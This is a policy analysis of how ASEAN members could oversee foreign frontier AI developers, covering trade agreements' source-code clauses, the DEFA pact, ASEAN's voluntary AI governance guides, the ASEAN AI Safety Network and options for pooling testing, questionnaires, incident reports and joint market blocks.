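CCIA lists ten concluded agreements of this type, none of them with Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines or Singapore. Vietnam and Thailand each published a framework with the United States in October 2025, outlining a later agreement. The Philippines settled on a tariff rate with Trump in July 2025. These three can still write digital rules without checking them against a signed agreement of this type, but they are negotiating, or may soon have to negotiate, with the United States, which has already shown what terms it wants.

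Vietnam has the most regulatory power to give up in trade agreements, especially its cybersecurity rules on local offices and data storage. Its AI Law would be easier to defend than those rules, because the dossiers that providers write generally don't have to include source code or model parameters. Indonesia has already given up much of its power to require local data storage.

Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, forbids discrimination against US digital products such as software. It was written before trade negotiators addressed source code, but Singapore has since accepted clauses limiting demands for source code in agreements with other partners. One of these is in the CPTPP, which also binds Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. The United States left that pact's predecessor in 2017, so a developer in California cannot invoke the clause, although the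 Canadian company Cohere could.

### ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members have also limited what they may demand from one another's companies. They signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of talks. It is the group's first legally binding agreement devoted to the digital economy and covers data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It is due to take effect 180 days after signing, in May 2027. It may start later in the Philippines, which would have to ratify it, a trade official told BusinessWorld in March.

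Singapore's trade ministry said in May, when talks on ASEAN's digital economy agreement ended, that the agreement protects source code (Abu Hassan, 2026). How much room it leaves for audits depends on the exact wording, which the governments kept confidential during the negotiations. *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reports that groups were still urging ASEAN to publish the text in September. Groups quoted in the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* were already worried in 2025 that governments would lose the ability to audit algorithms in sectors such as finance and energy.

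*Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) compares the source code provisions that negotiators could use as models. Mahusin and Prilliadi work at the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, which advises the region's governments.

| Existing agreement | What a regulator may do | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP; Indonesia–Australia | Order changes to code so that it complies with the law; no explicit right to see it | Not mentioned in the CPTPP |
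| Singapore's with the UK and South Korea | See code for investigations, enforcement and court cases | Protected if expressed in source code |
| Singapore's with the EU | See code before a product's launch, for conformity assessment, and afterwards | Not mentioned |

Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA ban forced disclosure as a condition for market access but allow regulators to see code before and after launch. Under the first model in the table, a health ministry could order a company to repair diagnostic software but would have no right to inspect it. The third model would allow the approval inspections that Malaysia's agreement with the United States probably rules out. Before the text was final, JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, expected something narrower, with exceptions for national security and no binding duties on AI. An exception limited to national security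 might cover a model that helps hackers, but is unlikely to cover one that gives bad advice about dengue.

Mahusin and Prilliadi argue that DEFA should leave space for existing national rules on access to code. Indonesia requires companies that write custom software for public bodies to hand over the source code or deposit it with a third party. Malaysian investigators can obtain code with a magistrate's warrant, and Thai agencies can disclose trade secrets to protect public health. These powers make it easier to examine a chatbot that a local firm built for a ministry, but they would seldom help with a foreign developer's model, whose code and weights are on servers abroad.

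Under DEFA, members that are ready can also start first and others can join later, according to Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong. *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, by the British industry body techUK, reports that Indonesia kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports. Indonesia's agreement with the United States leaves it less freedom, because Indonesia promised there to suspend that requirement.

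## What ASEAN's guidance and joint bodies add

ASEAN's digital economy agreement will bind its members, but its AI guidance is voluntary. The guidance consists mainly of a 2024 guide for organisations that build or use AI and a 2025 supplement on generative AI. ASEAN has also agreed to set up an AI safety network. None of these lets ASEAN give orders to developers, so they help enforcement only if members use them to learn about foreign models or to bargain jointly with the companies.

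### The 2024 Guide

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024), which ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, sets out seven principles. The table applies them to a hospital whose chatbot runs on a foreign company's model.

| Principle | What it asks for | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and explain its decisions | The hospital can tell patients, but only the developer knows how it trained the model |
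| Fairness and equity | Test for bias against particular groups and correct it | The hospital can test; the developer corrects the model |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before launch and protect the system from attack | Both |
| Human-centricity | Benefit people and avoid manipulative design | Both |
| Privacy and data governance | Obey data protection law and collect only what is needed | Both |
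| Accountability and integrity | Make named people responsible, and correct errors | The hospital, for its own service |
| Robustness and reliability | Check that results stay consistent when the input is unusual | The hospital can test; the developer corrects the model |

An organisation following the Guide also decides how much human control a system needs, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. With a "human in the loop", the AI only advises, as when a doctor makes the diagnosis. With a "human over the loop", the AI acts but a supervisor can step in, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. With a "human out of the loop", the AI acts alone, as when a shopping site recommends products. ASEAN advises keeping a human in the loop for high-risk systems and warns that people can start approving whatever a usually accurate system suggests.

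These categories suit an organisation that chooses what its AI is used for. A hospital could have a nurse check a chatbot's answers about fever before patients see them, but when a patient asks ChatGPT about a fever at home, no one else checks the answer.

ASEAN's advice on contracts bears most directly on foreign developers. A deployer can use its contract to require the developer to disclose its data sources, how it built the model and what safeguards it added. A deployer that buys a ready-made product and cannot get this information should judge how serious the gap is before using the product. This is sound advice, but a small hospital that has to accept a frontier developer's standard terms cannot require disclosure and can only judge the gap.

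The 2024 Guide covers "traditional AI", which mainly recommends, filters and predicts, so it applied to chatbots like ChatGPT only by analogy. It advises governments on training workers, supporting start-ups, funding research, promoting testing tools and informing the public. It contains nothing on how to investigate or penalise a company.

### The 2025 guide to generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* comes closer to the products that frontier developers sell. ASEAN (2025) lists "incorrect medical advice" among the mistakes that chatbots can make persuasively, and makes recommendations in nine areas. Several would help a regulator:

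- Developers, cloud companies, deployers and users would agree on who is responsible for what, as cloud companies and their customers already do.
- Developers would give the firms that use their models a common set of information, which ASEAN compares to a food label.
- Members would agree on what counts as an AI incident, drawing on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.
- Members would develop shared tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures, and list the testing tools they prefer.

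ASEAN presents all of these as areas "to explore". It addresses them to regional policymakers and leaves out recommendations to national governments, which alone could turn them into law.

The 2025 guide puts frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, in a section "for future consideration" and describes them as not widespread in ASEAN. That judgement was soon out of date, as little more than a year later Singapore was seeking testing agreements with developers, alarmed by an Anthropic model's ability to find software flaws. A hacker can use such a model against a bank in Bangkok no matter where the company trained it.

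The case studies also show that ASEAN had local builders in mind. They cover the consultancy Accenture's internal rules, a Singaporean testing toolkit, and language models from Vietnam and Thailand. The Vietnamese model has 3.7 billion parameters, and the Thai government is spending about US$3 million on the Thai one. The cases are useful to local builders, but none involves a foreign frontier developer.

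### Consensus and non-interference

ASEAN's Charter, in force since 2008, requires members to decide by consultation and consensus and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Members normally don't vote, so one that strongly objects can stop a proposal. A text on AI therefore has to satisfy Vietnam, which has an AI statute; Singapore, which has chosen not to pass one; and Laos, which has few officials to apply one.

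*Beyond the Matrix*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, links the guides' lack of enforcement to ASEAN's principle of non-interference. If ASEAN sent inspectors to check how a Vietnamese or Cambodian ministry had handled complaints about a chatbot, that government could object that they were interfering in its domestic administration. Both guides state that they are voluntary for members and do not change anyone's legal obligations.

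Unlike the European Commission, the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta cannot investigate or fine companies. Hazremi Hamid, its senior officer for AI governance, said in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* that the Secretariat's main role is to help governments reach consensus.

The ASEAN Charter allows members to carry out economic commitments at different speeds, an arrangement known as "ASEAN minus X", if they first agree to it by consensus. Governments can cooperate outside ASEAN's structures without that consensus. In 2017 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines began joint patrols against kidnappers in the Sulu Sea without waiting for the other members. The same three countries blocked Grok in January 2026, though each made its own decision.

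### What the guides have changed

ASEAN took much of the 2024 Guide from Singapore. Singapore led the drafting, according to *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a page by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Guide's four main parts, on internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication, match those of a framework Singapore published in 2020. The Guide's risk assessment form is also adapted from a Singaporean one.

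The influence on other members is harder to find. Brunei's voluntary guide, published in 2025, has almost the same title as ASEAN's and is the most likely to be based on it. Malaysia's national guidelines of September 2024 also have seven principles, but these come from its own AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025. Vietnam's AI Law has more in common with the EU's than with either guide.

The guides appear more often in diplomatic documents. ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) cites both. ASEAN's secretary-general called the 2024 Guide a "baseline standard" in a speech that July, published as ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). Hamid said before the signing that the digital economy agreement would include the seven principles. The principles would then be part of a binding text, but it would bind governments rather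 than companies. An official who wants a chatbot corrected would still need a national law that turns "safety" or "fairness" into a duty a company can breach.

So far the guides have mainly given the region a shared vocabulary. With it, a hospital in Manila and a bank in Jakarta can ask a developer for the same kinds of information in the same terms.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia proposed the network, and its digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*.

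The ASEAN AI Safety Network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, from the civil-society project CADE, describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The network supports ASEAN's existing meetings of digital officials, and its named partners are civil society, universities and industry. ASEAN's leaders left ministers to settle its structure and a "sustainable funding model". Its mandate does not let it demand documents from developers or order changes to models.

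In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The Star's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation* (2026) reported that the ministers also promised more joint safety work through the network and ASEAN's working group on AI governance. Later that year, Hamid still described the network as due "to be formally established". ASEAN has not published a budget, staff number or test results for it.

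Malaysia will probably bear much of the early cost. The network could share staff and equipment with MY-AISafe, the country's safety institute. But Malaysia has few people who can test frontier models, and if both bodies rely on them, the network may lead to more meetings but no more testing.

### Singapore's plans for 2027

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. The chair hosts the main meetings and shapes their agenda but cannot overrule the other members. Baharudin (2026) reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, wants to help more small businesses, workers and governments use AI. Singapore will put more money into shared language models, governance toolkits and training. It also wants to make it easier to move data across borders and to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together.

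These plans are mostly about AI adoption, but a toolkit that runs safety tests in Khmer or Lao would help a ministry check a foreign chatbot. Member states could start aligning their approaches by agreeing on a common definition of a serious incident.

Singapore seems to place more hope in global rules for the most dangerous models. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. A global body could deal with developers that ASEAN cannot reach, but it would need the support of the United States and China. ASEAN's members can start on smaller projects without the support of either country.

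### Four ways to pool capacity

Members could pool testing staff, questions to developers, incident reports, or their power to shut a company out.

| | What ASEAN's rules allow | Who might object | Who could go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing staff | The network may coordinate research and train officials | Finance ministries, and developers worried about leaks | Singapore and Malaysia |
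| Common questions to developers | The 2025 guide proposes common disclosures | Developers protecting trade secrets | Any two or more members |
| Shared incident reports | Members may share, but nothing obliges them to | Companies, and governments with something to hide | Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia |
| Joint blocks or market conditions | Members may act together under their own laws; ASEAN cannot order them to | The United States, companies, rights groups and members competing for investment | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines |

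Shared testing staff would not cost much. Twenty specialists at US$100,000 a year each would cost US$2 million a year, or about US$180,000 for each of the eleven members. Members contribute equally to the Secretariat's budget, so it is hard to raise more than the poorest will pay, but a host can cover the difference. Singapore did this for a regional team that responds to cyberattacks, opening its centre in 2024 and promising about US$10 million over ten years.

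The testers could start with public chatbots and open-weight models, which they can test without the developer's permission. Developers would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if the results went to eleven governments, including Myanmar's. A smaller group with strict confidentiality rules would have a better chance of getting access. Non-interference should not be a problem if the testers report on how models behave and leave members to decide what to do about it.

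A common questionnaire would need even fewer resources. It could cover which of the region's languages each developer tested, how often the model failed in each, what serious incidents the developer knows of, how much notice it gives before changing a model, and who answers a government's complaint. Kashyap's proposed contract terms cover much of this and could supply the remaining questions. Developers might prefer one form to eleven. The questionnaire would also fit the trade agreements with the United States, since it would not cover source code and would go to Alibaba as well as OpenAI.

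ASEAN could not punish a developer for ignoring the questionnaire. But the financial regulators in Singapore and Indonesia could tell banks to treat a missing answer as a risk, which would give the developer a commercial reason to reply. Members should start with the questionnaire because it needs the least money and trust and could give every regulator better information.

ASEAN members that shared incident reports would see when failures in different countries have the same cause. If hospitals in Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines each reported bad dengue advice from tools built on the same version of one model, the three health ministries could go to its developer together. The record would need only the model, version, language, date and type of failure. Leaving out personal data matters because some members have no data protection law.

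Companies may still resist if they think reports will reach the police or their competitors. Vietnam is the only ASEAN member whose AI law requires such reports, so the others would at first have less to contribute. Singapore's new regional cyberattack team gives officials some practice in sharing sensitive warnings, though governments sometimes hide even ordinary cyberattacks out of embarrassment.

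Joint blocks would put the most pressure on a provider but would be the hardest to organise. Suppose Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia together had 100 million weekly users of a chatbot, and 3 per cent paid US$5 a month. A six-month block would cost the provider US$90 million in revenue. If the provider also expected to lose US$27 million because other countries might copy the block, as in the earlier example for Indonesia, and thought the block had a 50 per cent chance of lasting, it would spend up to about US$58 million to comply. That is roughly twice what Indonesia could obtain alone, but not enough to make the provider accept a US$100 million delay to a new model. If the provider put the chance at 90 per cent, it would spend up to about US$105 million.

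The group would therefore gain most by convincing the provider that no member would drop out, but each would have a reason to do so. A country that restored access early could attract users, goodwill and perhaps a data centre. Indonesia and Malaysia also have to consider their trade agreements with the United States, and Singapore, which did not block Grok, would probably stay out. Rights groups would worry that a government might add criticism of its leaders to the grounds for a block. Members could limit that risk by covering only harms that their laws treat similarly, such as sexual images of children.

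Governments could coordinate in more modest ways. The three that banned Grok, for example, could have agreed on one test, run it in several languages and lifted their bans together once Grok passed, instead of negotiating with X separately. A group of governments could also write the same conditions into all their AI contracts.

### Whether voluntary guidance suits unequal members

The gap in readiness between members is the best argument for keeping the guides voluntary. One readiness index, cited by CSIS, ranks Singapore second in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. A binding rule that Laos could enforce would add little in Singapore. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praises the light touch partly for this reason, though the council represents US companies that would have to follow stricter rules. The Lowy Institute, an Australian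 think tank, adds that voluntary principles give poorer members time to build capacity and keep all members taking part.

The argument for joint action is that each government otherwise faces the same few companies alone. Hamid warned that differing approaches let companies "exploit the weakest regulatory environments". *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, 2026) argues that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing will not protect Southeast Asia from the damage that frontier AI may cause. Chua and colleagues want ASEAN to harmonise national approaches and cooperate more on research and risk management.

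Unequal capacity is a good reason not to impose the same duties on every member, but it is also a reason to share the work. Laos could use a list of known faults in a popular model without passing Vietnam's law or hiring Singapore's testers. The Lowy Institute's main proposal, a regional review of how members apply the voluntary principles, would do less for Laos. It might embarrass a government that had done nothing, but it would not show that government how a foreign model behaves in Lao or give the developer a reason to fix it.
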